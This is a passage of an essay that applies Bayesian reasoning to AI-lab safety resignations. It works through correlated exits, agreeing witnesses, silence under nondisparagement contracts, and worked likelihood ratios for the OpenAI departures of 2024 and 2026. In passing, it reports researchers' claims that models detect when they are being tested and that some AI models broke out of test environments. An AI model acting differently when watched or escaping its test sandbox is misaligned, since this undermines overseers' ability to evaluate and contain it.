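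The same method gives a rough count for the seven OpenAI exits of early 2024. Counting the joint firing of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov as one decision leaves six. Five of them had some connection with Superalignment or its leaders, and the sixth was Kokotajlo's. If the correlation was 0.5 among those five and 0.2 between each of them and Kokotajlo's, the effective number is about 2.1. With correlations of 0.3 and 0.1, it is about 2.9. The seven exits would then provide about as much evidence as two or three independent ones. This assumes that a firing is as informative as a resignation, which is doubtful.

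The four exits in October 2026 are worth at most two observations, because the three firings count as one decision and Robinson's resignation as another. They are worth slightly less if the Hugging Face break-in contributed to both decisions.

More elaborate calculations can account for differences in people's reliability as well as their links, but they can go badly wrong. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) showed that Clemen and Winkler's approach gives bizarre results when the sources' errors are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose one source's errors have four times the variance of another's. Together, the two are worth 1.8 copies of the better source if the correlation between their errors is 0.9, 3.1 copies if it is 0.95, and 13 if it is 0.99. The calculation uses the small differences between the sources to cancel out their shared error, which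 works only if the correlation is known very precisely. Nobody can estimate the link between two resignations that well, so a rough count of clusters is safer.

### When links make exits stronger evidence

In the examples so far, exits are about as closely linked at careful labs as at negligent ones. If exits are linked mainly at negligent labs, a cluster is itself a sign of negligence. For example, safety staff who discover that managers have hidden test results may discuss it and leave together, while people at a careful lab leave one at a time for their own reasons.

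Suppose the correlation between two researchers' decisions to leave is 0.5 at a negligent lab and 0 at a careful one. The chance that both leave is then 19.5% at the negligent lab and 1% at the careful one, a ratio of 19.5. If the decisions were independent at both labs, the ratio would be 9. Seeing both researchers leave therefore raises the probability of neglect to 83%, compared with 69% if the decisions were independent.

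The effect can also go the other way if rivals prefer to hire whole teams from well-run labs, because exits may then be correlated at careful labs and independent at negligent ones. If the same two correlations are swapped, two exits have a ratio of only 1.6, which is lower than the ratio for a single exit.

Some links make a second exit less likely, as when a lab responds to the first with retention bonuses. The correlation is then negative, and the formula gives an effective number of independent observations larger than the number of exits. If ρ is −0.05, one exit reduces the next researcher's chance of leaving from 30% to 26.5% at a negligent lab, and from 10% to 5.5% at a careful one. The second exit then has a likelihood ratio of 4.8 rather than 3.

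A respected colleague's decision to stay can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of staff who would lose a lot by leaving, suppose one of them would normally leave over a mild worry, but will leave only with strong evidence if a trusted colleague has looked into the matter and stayed. The colleague's decision raises the ratio for that person's exit from 2 (a 60% chance of leaving a negligent lab against 30% for a careful one) to 10 (20% against 2%).

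*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) works through a similar case. Two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The prior probability of sabotage is 50%. Working alone, each expert is wrong 20% of the time. If Bailey sees Campbell's report first, Bailey is wrong 10% of the time when that report is correct and 40% when it is wrong.

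| What the experts report | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | If Bailey saw Campbell's report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bailey says sabotage; Campbell's report is unknown | 80% | 84% |
| Both say sabotage | 94% | 90% |
| Bailey says sabotage, Campbell says not | 50% | 60% |

The link weakens the evidence only when Bailey and Campbell agree. When they disagree, Bailey has rejected Campbell's usually correct report, and Bailey is more likely to do that with good evidence. When only Bailey's report is available, it is more reliable because it also draws on Campbell's work. Likewise, a researcher who consulted several colleagues before resigning may provide better evidence than one who consulted nobody, as long as the outsider doesn't also count the colleagues' exits in full. A later paper, *Dependencies in evidential reports* (Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), proved that dependence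 can strengthen evidence when reports are incomplete or contradict each other.

Almost every wave of resignations contains contradictory evidence, because some people leave and others stay. Suppose five people on a team of 30 leave. If all 30 decided independently, the 25 decisions to stay have a combined likelihood ratio of about 0.002, which outweighs the five exits and lowers the probability of neglect from 20% to 10%.

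If the decisions have a correlation of 0.5 in the model where each lab has its own leaving rate, the ratio for the five exits shrinks to 4.3. The 25 decisions to stay are also correlated, so they provide weaker evidence too, and their ratio moves closer to 1, at 0.43. The overall ratio is 1.9, and the probability of neglect rises to 32%. An outsider who discounted the exits for being linked but counted every decision to stay in full would wrongly conclude that the lab was almost certainly careful.

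People find these exceptions hard to recognise. Pilditch and colleagues asked 200 Americans whether the sabotage case was stronger when Bailey had seen Campbell's report, when Bailey hadn't, or equally strong either way. To check these answers against each participant's own assumptions, they also asked how much seeing the report would change Bailey's chance of a mistake. Only 34% of participants gave the answer their assumptions implied when Bailey's report was the only one available, and 36% did when the experts disagreed, which is about what guessing among three options would produce.

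## Do the leavers' statements add evidence that their exits do not?

Someone who leaves a lab may also report what they saw there. The exit and the report are separate pieces of evidence, and two people's reports may be independent even if their exits are not, or the reverse. Two friends may decide to leave together, yet each describe a failure on a different project. Two people who have never met may leave months apart and repeat the same rumour.

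This example uses the usual prior of 20% and a likelihood ratio of 3 for an exit. It also assumes that 40% of people who leave a negligent lab report a specific safety failure, compared with 10% of those who leave a careful one, so a report has a likelihood ratio of 4. The friends' exits count once and their reports count twice, which gives a combined likelihood ratio of 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 and a 92% probability of neglect. The strangers' exits count twice and their rumour counts once, which gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 and a probability of 90%. With the exits alone, the probabilities would be 43% for the friends and 69% for the strangers.

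### When witnesses agree on a detail

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, their agreement can make it very probable, even if each report alone counts for little. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, traces the later debate. Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement could be convincing even if each report had no credibility on its own. Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that this is impossible if the reports are conditionally independent. A report with no credibility is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so its likelihood ratio is 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. Erik Olsson later extended the result to cases where nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are.

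Poston replies that agreement does support the truth of reports under a different model, which scores how well claims explain each other instead of using probabilities. *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) shows that, even within probability theory, the impossibility results do not apply when the witnesses agree on incidental details.

For example, suppose a lab has promised to run 20 safety tests on a new model. An outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that it skipped exactly one, and has no idea which. Two bitter former employees would each accuse the lab of skipping a test whether or not it had. If it did skip one, each has a 50% chance of knowing which and naming it. If they don't know, or if the lab skipped nothing, they name a test at random.

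One accusation leaves the probability that the lab skipped a test at 10%, since the accuser would have made one anyway. But suppose both name the same test. If the lab skipped none, they would match by luck one time in 20. If it skipped one, they would match 28.75% of the time, mostly because both knew. The likelihood ratio is 5.75, and the probability rises to 39%. With n tests and a chance r that each accuser knows the answer, the ratio is

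1 + r² × (n − 1)

so a match on one test out of many is much stronger evidence than a match on one out of two. This holds only if the accusers did not confer. The last column below allows a 10% chance that one of them simply repeated the other's accusation.

| Tests they could have named | Ratio if they never conferred | Probability that the lab skipped one | Probability with a 10% chance of copying |
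| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.25 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 2 | 18% | 15% |
| 20 | 5.75 | 39% | 22% |
| 100 | 26 | 74% | 25% |

With 100 tests, a match by chance is rare, but copying produces matches just as often however many tests there are. If the chance of copying is 10%, even a very specific detail can't raise the ratio above 3.25. An outsider who hears two leavers tell the same very specific story therefore learns most by finding out whether they had talked to each other.

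Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, discuss "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which people trust independent witnesses more when their shared story is initially less plausible. The philosopher Jonathan Cohen had claimed that a lower initial probability leads to a higher final one. Olsson showed that this isn't true in general, and that in the simplest case a story that starts out less likely is still less likely after the witnesses agree. In the example, if the outsider had started at 1% instead of 10%, a match among 20 tests would raise the probability to only about 5%. An odd detail helps because liars and guessers would rarely come up with the same one.

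The accusers also need the right kind of independence. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?*, point out that two independent testimonies in a criminal trial are more trustworthy than one if the crime screens them off from each other, but may not be otherwise. Screening off means that, once we know whether the crime happened, one testimony makes the other no more or less likely.

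### Does someone who relies on another person add anything?

Many leavers have talked to each other, so we often can't expect their statements to be fully independent. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Even a thousand such followers add no evidence to the guru's word. Goldman showed that the same can be true of followers who sometimes disagree. Suppose Ben agrees with 80% of what Ana says about the lab, and is as likely to agree when she is wrong as when she is right. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 80/80, or 1, so it adds no evidence. The ratio would also be 1 if he agreed with only 40% of what she says, as long as he was equally likely to agree whether she was right or wrong.

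Ben's agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when Ana is right than when she is wrong. If he would agree 80% of the time when she is right and 40% when she is wrong, his agreement doubles the odds that she is right. This could happen if he saw the facts himself, or if he checked her account for errors and found none.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady objects that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Coady thinks this matters for rumours too. If people pass on only the rumours they find credible, for instance, hearing one from several people could be stronger evidence than hearing it once.

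Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013 and rejected the idea that a dependent opinion carries no weight. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* illustrates Lackey's argument with a logic exam. You cheat by looking at the answers of three equally good students. Anna disagrees with Beth and Chad, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. For Lackey, the weight of Chad's answer would depend on how he copied. If he checked Beth's answer before accepting it, two people have examined that answer and only one has examined Anna's. If he didn't check it but had good reason to think Beth reliable, you have learned something in Beth's favour. If he would have copied anyone, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes that to his irrationality, which means he isn't Beth's equal.

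Goldman and Lackey are close in practice. Both give weight to a person who thinks before agreeing and none to someone who only repeats what others say. They differ over whether "dependence" is the right explanation, and Barnett gives a good example in favour of keeping it. Dawn tells the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people do it by the way chickens walk. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the chances are about even. The millions are rational and competent, but because they all use the same method, their answers together provide no more evidence than one of them would alone.

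Barnett asks whether an outsider could have predicted the agreement. A second opinion adds nothing if you could predict it with certainty from the first, but it adds something if the first only made it more likely. This question is useful for judging statements by AI safety researchers, because many of them learned the same arguments from the same people. When a researcher resigns and repeats a view they have always held, such as that competition makes labs reckless, the statement is sincere and well informed, but anyone who knew them could have predicted it. A report that managers had cancelled a particular test would add more evidence, because it would have been much harder to predict.

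### Accusers who wait for each other

Some leavers speak only after others have spoken. Economists have studied how waiting affects the credibility of accusations, mostly with sexual misconduct in mind, where reports are often the only evidence.

*Credibility of Crime Allegations* (Lee and Suen, 2020) models accusers who are either victims or people with a grudge against an innocent person. Both lose equally by speaking out and want the same result, and one accusation is not enough to bring an arrest. Because offenders tend to offend repeatedly, a real victim has more reason than a false accuser to think that other victims may come forward if she does. She is therefore readier to go first, while a false accuser is more likely to wait until someone else has made an accusation. As a result, the public is right to give less weight to a delayed accusation than to a prompt one.

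If a lab repeatedly neglects safety, an engineer who saw it skip a test can expect that colleagues noticed similar things. Someone who invented the story can't expect this, and so has more reason to wait until others have complained. This is a reason to trust the first specific complaint more than the fifth. But delay is a weaker sign of invention at an AI lab, because contracts and unvested shares can keep honest people quiet for months.

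*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a more pessimistic result by letting the offender plan ahead. Suppose a court convicts anyone who has probably committed at least one offence, without having to decide which, and the punishment is severe. In the paper's basic model, with two possible offences, the court convicts only when both witnesses accuse. An offender can then get away with one offence and never commits two. A witness who sees an offence therefore expects the other to have seen nothing, and fears accusing alone. A witness who has seen nothing thinks it more likely that the other has seen an offence, which makes a malicious accusation safer. Both effects make accusations less informative. As the number of witnesses grows, even their combined reports become less informative.

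The problem disappears in their model if the court judges each charge separately. The drawback is that a defendant who is 80% likely to have committed each of two unrelated offences, and so 96% likely to have committed at least one, would go free if the court required 90% certainty for a specific charge. An outsider who only wants a probability can use the 96%. But if journalists and regulators act on the number of complaints about a lab, however weak the evidence for each, they may give people a reason to complain because others will. It is safer for journalists and regulators to ask how well the evidence supports each specific claim.

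Employees' silence may also be least reassuring at the worst labs. Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), in *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era*, find that people underreport misconduct if and only if it is widespread. Reports from several people corroborate each other, so each person's willingness to speak depends on whether others will, which nobody can be sure of. This uncertainty doesn't arise when misconduct affects only one person.

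### Recording claims before anyone compares them

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposed a way to collect accusations without making anyone go first. A person deposits an accusation with a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret until a set number of other people have accused the same person, then passes all the accusations to the authorities. Depositors don't know whether anyone has made an earlier accusation, so they can't be copying one unless they have colluded. If several students independently describe the same unusual behaviour by a professor, the match is strong evidence. Ayres and Unkovic also suggest escrows for people who report misconduct by companies and governments.

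In the skipped-tests example, an escrow brings the chance of copying close to zero, so a match among 100 tests raises the probability to 74% instead of 25%. But it also makes accusing someone less risky. Lee and Suen analysed Callisto, an escrow that eight American universities had adopted by 2017. They found that two reports from it are less credible than two prompt reports made in the open, because an escrow removes false accusers' reason to wait longer than real victims do. Under some conditions, two escrowed reports are even less credible than an open report followed by a delayed one. Victims using an escrow may therefore stop reporting altogether if the authorities demand strong evidence. Cheng and Hsiaw also find that confidential "holding tanks" can encourage reporting but can backfire.

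The accusers in Lee and Suen's model, however, say only that someone is guilty, so their reports have no details to match. An escrow for lab employees would work best if it asked each of them what happened, on which project and when. Some accusations would stay in escrow because nobody else made one, so Ayres and Unkovic would let people stop waiting and complain alone.

A journalist can serve part of the same purpose. Lee and Suen cite the *New York Times*, which gathered accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein from several women before publishing any. A memo dated before the wave began would also show that a leaver had not borrowed the complaint from a colleague who left earlier.

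### What the leavers reported

Most of the public statements from the waves of 2024 and 2026 contain more opinion than observation.

| Person | Statement | What kind of evidence it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | Superalignment had been "struggling for compute" | First-hand fact |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, 2024 | He had written a memo about weak security | First-hand fact |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | He had lost confidence in how OpenAI would behave near AGI | Judgement of the lab |
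| Ilya Sutskever, 2024 | OpenAI would build AGI safely | Favourable judgement of the lab |
| Ryan Lowe, 2024 | He had new projects | No stated complaint |
| Mrinank Sharma, 2026 | The world is in peril | No definite reason for leaving |
| Zoë Hitzig, 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT would be harmful | Judgement of a public plan |
| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | The labs are in a reckless race | Shared opinion about the race |
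| David Robinson, 2026 | OpenAI rushes from launch to launch | Judgement by someone who oversaw safety reports for 12 launches |
| Tomek Korbak, 2026 | OpenAI objected to Korbak's contacts with METR | First-hand fact about the firing |

Leike's statement is the most useful for testing whether OpenAI neglected safety. As co-head of the team, he was in a position to know how much computing power it got. His claim about this was specific enough for OpenAI to rebut with figures, and outsiders could compare it with OpenAI's public pledge to give the team a fifth of the company's computing power. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had failed to keep that pledge. The report adds independent evidence only if its source had separate knowledge and wasn't repeating what Leike had told the team.

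Kokotajlo's judgement is harder to weigh. He said it had slowly become clear "to many of us" that OpenAI would not become more responsible as it got closer to AGI, but those people may have reached that conclusion from separate experiences or by talking to each other. Korbak's account is evidence of how OpenAI treats staff who talk to outside evaluators, but not much evidence of how well OpenAI tests its models. The letter that the three fired researchers published counts as one account, except where one of them describes something the others did not witness.

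Readers disagree about what leavers have complained of. In one online discussion, people argued over whether several former OpenAI employees had objected to its safety policies when they left. A former employee then wrote that distrust of OpenAI's leaders, but not bad safety policies, had been a significant factor in leaving. Someone counting resignations "over safety" could reasonably have included or excluded that one.

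Coxon's statements differ a lot from what people take his exit to mean. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he never called the labs' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Coxon told Axios, in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later. So the most famous resignation of 2026 came with first-hand testimony that counts slightly against the hypothesis that Anthropic neglects safety, though four months in pretraining may not have given him much chance to see such compromises.

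Coxon also reported first-hand that the models detect when people are testing them, which he called "a daily fact" of the work. This is a reason to worry about how well anyone can test AI, but it applies to careful labs too.

### Silence with a common cause

If leavers are free to speak, those who report nothing also provide evidence. In the earlier example, 60% of people leaving a negligent lab and 90% of people leaving a careful one report no failure, so each silence has a ratio of 2/3. If five leavers each decided separately to say nothing, their silence would have a combined ratio of 0.13. If their exits were also independent, the silence would reduce the combined ratio for the exits from 243 to 32. If they had left in one joint decision, the silence would reduce the ratio from 3 to about 0.4, which favors the careful lab.

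For years, people leaving OpenAI were not free in this way. Many employees earned more from their equity in the company than from their salaries. The papers they signed on joining said they would lose that equity, including the part they had already earned, unless they signed a "general release" within 60 days of leaving. Few paid much attention to this condition. The release turned out to contain a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI, and leavers could not reveal that the promise existed. Even those who signed could sell their equity only at events run by the company, which could exclude them.

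One contract therefore gave many people the same reason to keep quiet. Suppose there is an 80% chance that such a contract binds all five leavers, whether or not the lab is negligent, and that otherwise each decides separately whether to speak. The chance that all five stay silent is then 82% at a negligent lab and 92% at a careful one, a ratio of 0.89. Their silence is much weaker evidence that the lab is careful than the silence of one person who was free to speak.

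The terms did not bind everyone. Kokotajlo refused to sign, and Cullen O'Keefe said he was under no obligation to avoid criticising the company. Even someone who had signed would probably have broken the agreement if they knew that OpenAI was about to cause a catastrophe, so the leavers' silence in 2024 was still some evidence against the most extreme claims. It was weak evidence against ordinary neglect, such as too few staff or rushed tests, because people might not think exposing it was worth losing a fortune.

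After the terms became public in May 2024, OpenAI said that it would not take equity from people who refused to sign, and Altman promised to fix the paperwork. A change like this can produce a wave of criticism, because everyone who has been waiting can speak at once. The timing of their statements would then reflect when they became free to speak, not when the lab got worse. Saunders resigned in February 2024 and at first declined to say why, then explained his decision to senators later that year. His delay fits this pattern, although nobody has shown that the contract caused it. Many former employees also still owned equity, so they had a financial reason to stay quiet even if they had not promised to.

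The contract itself is evidence about OpenAI, but an outsider should count it only once, however many people it silenced. It is only moderate evidence of neglect, since a company may want to suppress criticism of many things besides its safety work.

### Did Coxon's colleagues add a new observation?

Hubinger and Marks publicly agreed with Coxon. How much evidence their agreement added depends on which of Coxon's claims is in question, although the three insiders appeared to be testifying to the same thing.

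Coxon had written that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone, and that this was not a marketing stunt. Hubinger and Marks are excellent witnesses for this claim because each knows what he believes, and Marks could also report on his colleagues. Both had read Coxon's post first, but they did not need to rely on it.

They added much less to the claim that AI is that dangerous. Nolan pointed out that Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was close to the results of a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers. Their typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome, and 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of AI. Anyone who knew how alignment researchers think could have predicted that Hubinger would be at least as worried, so by Barnett's test this part of the agreement mostly repeated a known belief. Marks cited AI models that had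 broken out of test environments, but those incidents were already public.

Hubinger could say with more authority than Coxon that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, because he was describing his own department's work. He added that the company was not clearly on track to get one. But this is weak evidence that Anthropic neglects safety, because a careful lab could easily lack a plan for a problem that nobody has solved, and Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best". Suppose 95% of negligent labs and 85% of careful ones would have no plan. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.1, which raises the probability of neglect from 20% to 22%. The ratio would be higher for an outsider who had assumed that any careful lab must have a plan by now.

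Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He was describing the whole field, so his statement is even weaker evidence about Anthropic in particular.

Hubinger and Marks also chose to reply, and colleagues who thought Coxon was wrong may have preferred to say nothing. Two agreeing replies therefore don't show what share of Anthropic's staff agreed. Both men wrote bluntly under their own names while still working at Anthropic, which suggests that its employees had some freedom to criticise it. If so, their silence about specific safety failures may be more informative than the silence of people who had signed OpenAI's release, though Anthropic's employees also had jobs and shares to lose.

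## How should an outsider update, step by step?

An outsider can easily be selective when correcting for links between leavers, for people who stayed and for what leavers report. Someone who distrusts a lab can count every resignation in full, while someone who likes it can discount resignations by finding a link between any two leavers. Making the corrections in a fixed order makes this harder, especially if the outsider writes down each judgement before seeing the total.

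1. Fix the hypothesis and the prior before counting. Name the lab, say what would count as neglect, and give both a date. The prior should already include everything public by then, such as a boardroom crisis or a security incident.
2. List every exit from the team during the period, including the dull ones, and count the comparable staff who stayed. Choose the team and the period before looking at who left.
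3. Draw the links. Connect people who shared a manager, a project, a triggering event or a next employer, and note who left first.
4. Group the exits by cause. People who left through a single decision, such as a joint firing, count once.
5. Give each group a likelihood ratio. Estimate how often such an exit would happen at a negligent lab and how often at a careful one, and write down both percentages.
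6. Give later members of a group only what they add. For the second person, both percentages take the first exit as given.
7. Multiply the ratios, then discount the product for any cause that the groups share.
8. Vary the assumptions and report the range.

A specific fact that a leaver reports, such as a cancelled test, gets a separate ratio after step 7.

### The seven OpenAI exits of early 2024

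The hypothesis is that in January 2024 OpenAI neglected safety much more than outsiders believed, and its prior probability is 20%. January falls after the boardroom crisis and before the first of the seven exits, so the prior already reflects any sign of neglect an outsider saw in the crisis. The date also matters because neglect can mean having too few people working on safety, in which case the exits could make the hypothesis true by June even if it was false in January.

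There are at least two lists of seven exits. One in the comments on *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*, a May 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, has Cullen O'Keefe in place of Ryan Lowe. Neither is known to have complained about safety on leaving, so each of their exits gets a ratio of about 1, and it hardly matters which list is right. If every exit instead had a ratio of 3, adding O'Keefe as an eighth would triple the odds.

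If Kokotajlo's figure of about 30 AGI safety staff includes all seven, about 23 were still there in mid-May. The LessWrong comments count departures from a smaller group, the 12 people who wrote OpenAI's paper on "weak-to-strong generalization", which asks whether a weaker AI model can supervise a stronger one. Four of them had left: Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Izmailov. Their work on the same project is another link to draw between them.

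| Exit or group | Ratio | Reason for the ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | Resigned over how OpenAI would behave near AGI, at great cost |
| Sutskever | 3 | Very well informed, but had lost a fight with the chief executive and praised the company on leaving |
| Leike, given Sutskever's exit | 1.5 | Might have followed a close ally out of a careful lab too |
| Aschenbrenner and Izmailov | 1.2 | Both kinds of lab fire people they believe have leaked secrets |
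| Saunders | 1.3 | Worked on Superalignment, but gave no reason at the time |
| Lowe | 1 | Mentioned only new projects |

These ratios are illustrative, and they measure how much evidence each exit gives an outsider, not the judgement or honesty of the person who left. Lowe's exit has a ratio of 1 because people probably leave careful and negligent labs for new projects about equally often.

Sutskever's ratio of 3 is the most debatable. One LessWrong commenter thought he was clearly leaving because he didn't believe Altman should be in charge. Another quoted a New York Times report that he had never returned to work after the crisis, although a third replied that he had been working remotely. If his exit was certain once Altman came back, he would have left either kind of lab, so the ratio is close to 1.

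According to Fortune (2024), Leike announced his resignation immediately after Sutskever, a close colleague. A ratio of 1.5 could mean that, once Sutskever had gone, Leike had a 60% chance of leaving a negligent lab and a 40% chance of leaving a careful one. This ratio is cautious, and one nearer to 3 is also defensible because Leike described a disagreement that had begun long before he resigned.

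The product is

3 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.3 × 1 ≈ 21

and it raises the odds from 1 to 4 to about 5.3 to 1, a probability of 84%. This leaves out the people who stayed, whom the sensitivity test below brings in.

Step 7 is to identify what the groups have in common, mainly the crisis of November 2023. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so each exit's logarithm measures how much evidence it supplies. The exits with a documented connection to the crisis (Sutskever's, Kokotajlo's and the joint firing that included Aschenbrenner) supply more than three-quarters of the logarithm of the combined ratio, 21. If these exits were equally likely under either hypothesis once the crisis was known, they would add nothing to a prior that already included the crisis.

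In his interview with Goldman, Kokotajlo said he had no access to what went on behind the scenes during the crisis. If he was reacting to what everybody could see, his reaction gives outsiders little new information. But he also said that his concerns about OpenAI's changing culture began before the crisis, and those concerns came from working there.

Suppose, then, that half of the evidence remains. Halving the logarithm of a ratio means taking the square root of the ratio, and the square root of 21 is about 4.6. The odds become 1.15 to 1, a probability of 53%.

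| How the seven exits count | Combined ratio | Probability of neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent, with a ratio of 3 each | 2,187 | 99.8% |
| Independent, each with its own ratio | 51 | 93% |
| Leike's exit given Sutskever's; the firings as one | 21 | 84% |
| Logarithm halved for the crisis | 4.6 | 53% |

The second row uses a ratio of 3 for Leike and 1.2 for each firing. Most of the fall from 2,187 happens in this row, before any correction for links between the exits. A ratio of 3 suits a senior researcher who resigns in protest, but only some of the seven did that. The final ratio is 4.6, so on these assumptions the effective number for the whole wave is about 1.4 independent exits with a ratio of 3 each.

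Halving the logarithm is a rule of thumb, which an outsider can check with a more explicit model. Suppose there is an even chance that the crisis alone drove these people out, as it would have done at either kind of lab. Otherwise they acted on what they knew, and the ratio of 21 applies. If such a set of exits is five times as likely when the crisis alone drives people out as when people at a careful lab act on what they know, the combined ratio is (5 + 21) / (5 + 1), or 4.3, which is close to the 4.6 from halving. If it is 50 times as likely, the ratio is (50 + 21) / (50 + 1), or 1.4, and the probability of neglect is only 26%, so someone could reasonably discount the evidence much more than halving does.

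### Which assumption matters most?

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were, starting from 53%.

| Assumption | Values tried | Probability of neglect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of the logarithm that survives the crisis discount | None to all | 20% to 84% |
| Prior | 5% to 50% | 19% to 82% |
| The 23 who stayed | Independent evidence to no evidence | 21% to 53% |
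| Ratio for Sutskever, or for Kokotajlo | 1 to 6 | 40% to 62% |
| Ratio for Leike, given Sutskever | 1 to 3 | 48% to 62% |
| Ratio for Saunders | 1 to 3 | 50% to 64% |
| Ratio for the joint firing | 1 to 3 | 51% to 64% |

The discount for the crisis changes the result most, and the prior changes it almost as much. Any one person's ratio matters far less. For example, a disagreement about why Saunders left can change the result by at most 14 percentage points. Two outsiders who argue about his reasons may never notice that they also disagree about how many people would have left any lab after such a crisis.

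The people who stayed could also matter a great deal. If the chances of leaving within a year are the usual 30% at a negligent lab and 10% at a careful one, the chances of leaving within the six months after the crisis are about 16% and 5%. Each decision to stay then has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/0.95, or 0.88. If 23 such decisions were independent, their combined ratio would be about 0.06, which would cancel almost all the evidence from the exits.

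The 23 people who stayed surely did not decide independently. Most of them had similar equity and contracts, and all of them had been through the same crisis. Kokotajlo also warned in the Goldman interview that majority opinion and personal incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside a company. If the correlation between decisions to stay is 0.3, the 23 decisions provide only as much evidence as about three independent ones, and the probability is 49% instead of 53%. By Kokotajlo's figures, about seven of the 23 had also left by August, so some of them had not left yet rather than decided to stay.

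The leavers' reports can change the probability more than most of the exits do. Saunders's later testimony about losing faith in OpenAI is a reason to raise the ratio of 1.3, perhaps to 3, which brings the probability to 64%. Leike's report that his team was short of computing power describes OpenAI's resources rather than a reaction to the crisis, so the discount for the crisis need not apply to it. With the ratio of 4 used earlier for a specific report of a safety failure, it would raise the probability from 53% to 82% on its own.

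### October 2026 in brief

The same procedure is quicker for the four exits around 1 October 2026 because they form only two groups: the three dismissals after one investigation, and Robinson's resignation.

The outsider should set the prior as of a date after the summer's security incident. In late August, METR published a detailed report on the Hugging Face break-in, according to ABC News. An outsider who learned from the incident that OpenAI's controls were weak should have included that in the prior by September. The prior below is again 20%, so that the two waves are easy to compare.

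Careful and negligent labs would both dismiss people who broke rules on sensitive information, but a negligent lab has more reason to object when its staff talk to an outside evaluator. The three dismissals therefore get a ratio of 1.5. Robinson's resignation gets a ratio of 3. He had overseen the launch safety reports and, according to Bot Mutiny, described himself as one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. He complained that OpenAI's trial and error "guarantees periodic failures" and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

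Robinson's account provides less evidence than it might because it is hard to check. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the problem was the culture, not a missing rule. An outsider can find out whether a rule exists, but even people who work in the same culture can honestly disagree about it.

The two groups have a combined ratio of 4.5, which gives a probability of 53%. Both are linked to the Hugging Face incident, so the ratio should be discounted somewhat. The discount should probably be smaller than for 2024, because the incident gave Robinson an example of what was wrong but is not known to have made him leave. If we keep three-quarters of the logarithm, the ratio is 3.1 and the probability is 44%. By comparison, four independent exits with a ratio of 3 each would give 95%.

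New coverage of a resignation doesn't add to the count. A week after Robinson's essay, NPR interviewed him and called him the latest tech employee to quit over AI safety (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*).

For 2026, a prior somewhere between 20% and 53%, the result for 2024, makes more sense than either figure. Starting from 53% would be right if neglect is a lasting trait of the company, and an outsider who did so would finish at 78%. But OpenAI had replaced many of its staff and several of its leaders by 2026, so part of what an outsider learned about it in 2024 may no longer apply.

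### How far can exits move someone who is already sure?

Two commenters on the LessWrong post disagreed about how much they had learned from Sutskever's and Leike's resignations. The first wrote that the resignations "don't negatively impact my p(doom) in the obvious way", p(doom) being the probability that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad. This commenter thought that OpenAI's safety commitments had already proved to be for show and that its alignment staff had no power to change the company's direction. The second asked how anyone could have been sure of this beforehand. This commenter had only suspected it, and so considered the resignations "a significant negative update".

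They could both have been reasoning correctly. Here is what the combined ratio of 4.6 does to four different priors:

| Prior | Probability after the exits | Change in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 4% | 3 |
| 20% | 53% | 33 |
| 50% | 82% | 32 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

Evidence of a given strength moves people most when they are unsure. A likelihood ratio of 4.6 can raise a probability by at most 36 points, from 32% to 68%. Someone who starts at 95% can rise by at most five points.

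The first commenter already had public evidence in OpenAI's enthusiasm for commercial products, the November 2023 crisis, and reported plans to spend trillions of dollars on chip production. Superalignment was also the approach this commenter would have expected from a company that wanted only to look safe. Kokotajlo's resignation had contributed slightly to the commenter's view too. Anyone whose prior already includes that exit would count it twice by including it in the wave, so their remaining update should be even smaller.

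Someone this confident who expected the exits should have become much less confident if nobody had left. In the earlier example of six researchers who all stay after a crisis, the ratio was 0.06, which would lower 95% confidence to about even odds. Someone who would have stayed at 95% in that case too was not treating exits as evidence.

The best argument for the second commenter is that people can be suspicious on little evidence. In early 2024 an outsider could still believe that OpenAI had set up Superalignment in good faith and was struggling to supply it with computing power. The team's two leaders knew much better than outsiders whether that was true, and both left. People also easily feel afterwards that they knew all along, so a claim to have been sure deserves more trust if the person wrote down a probability beforehand.

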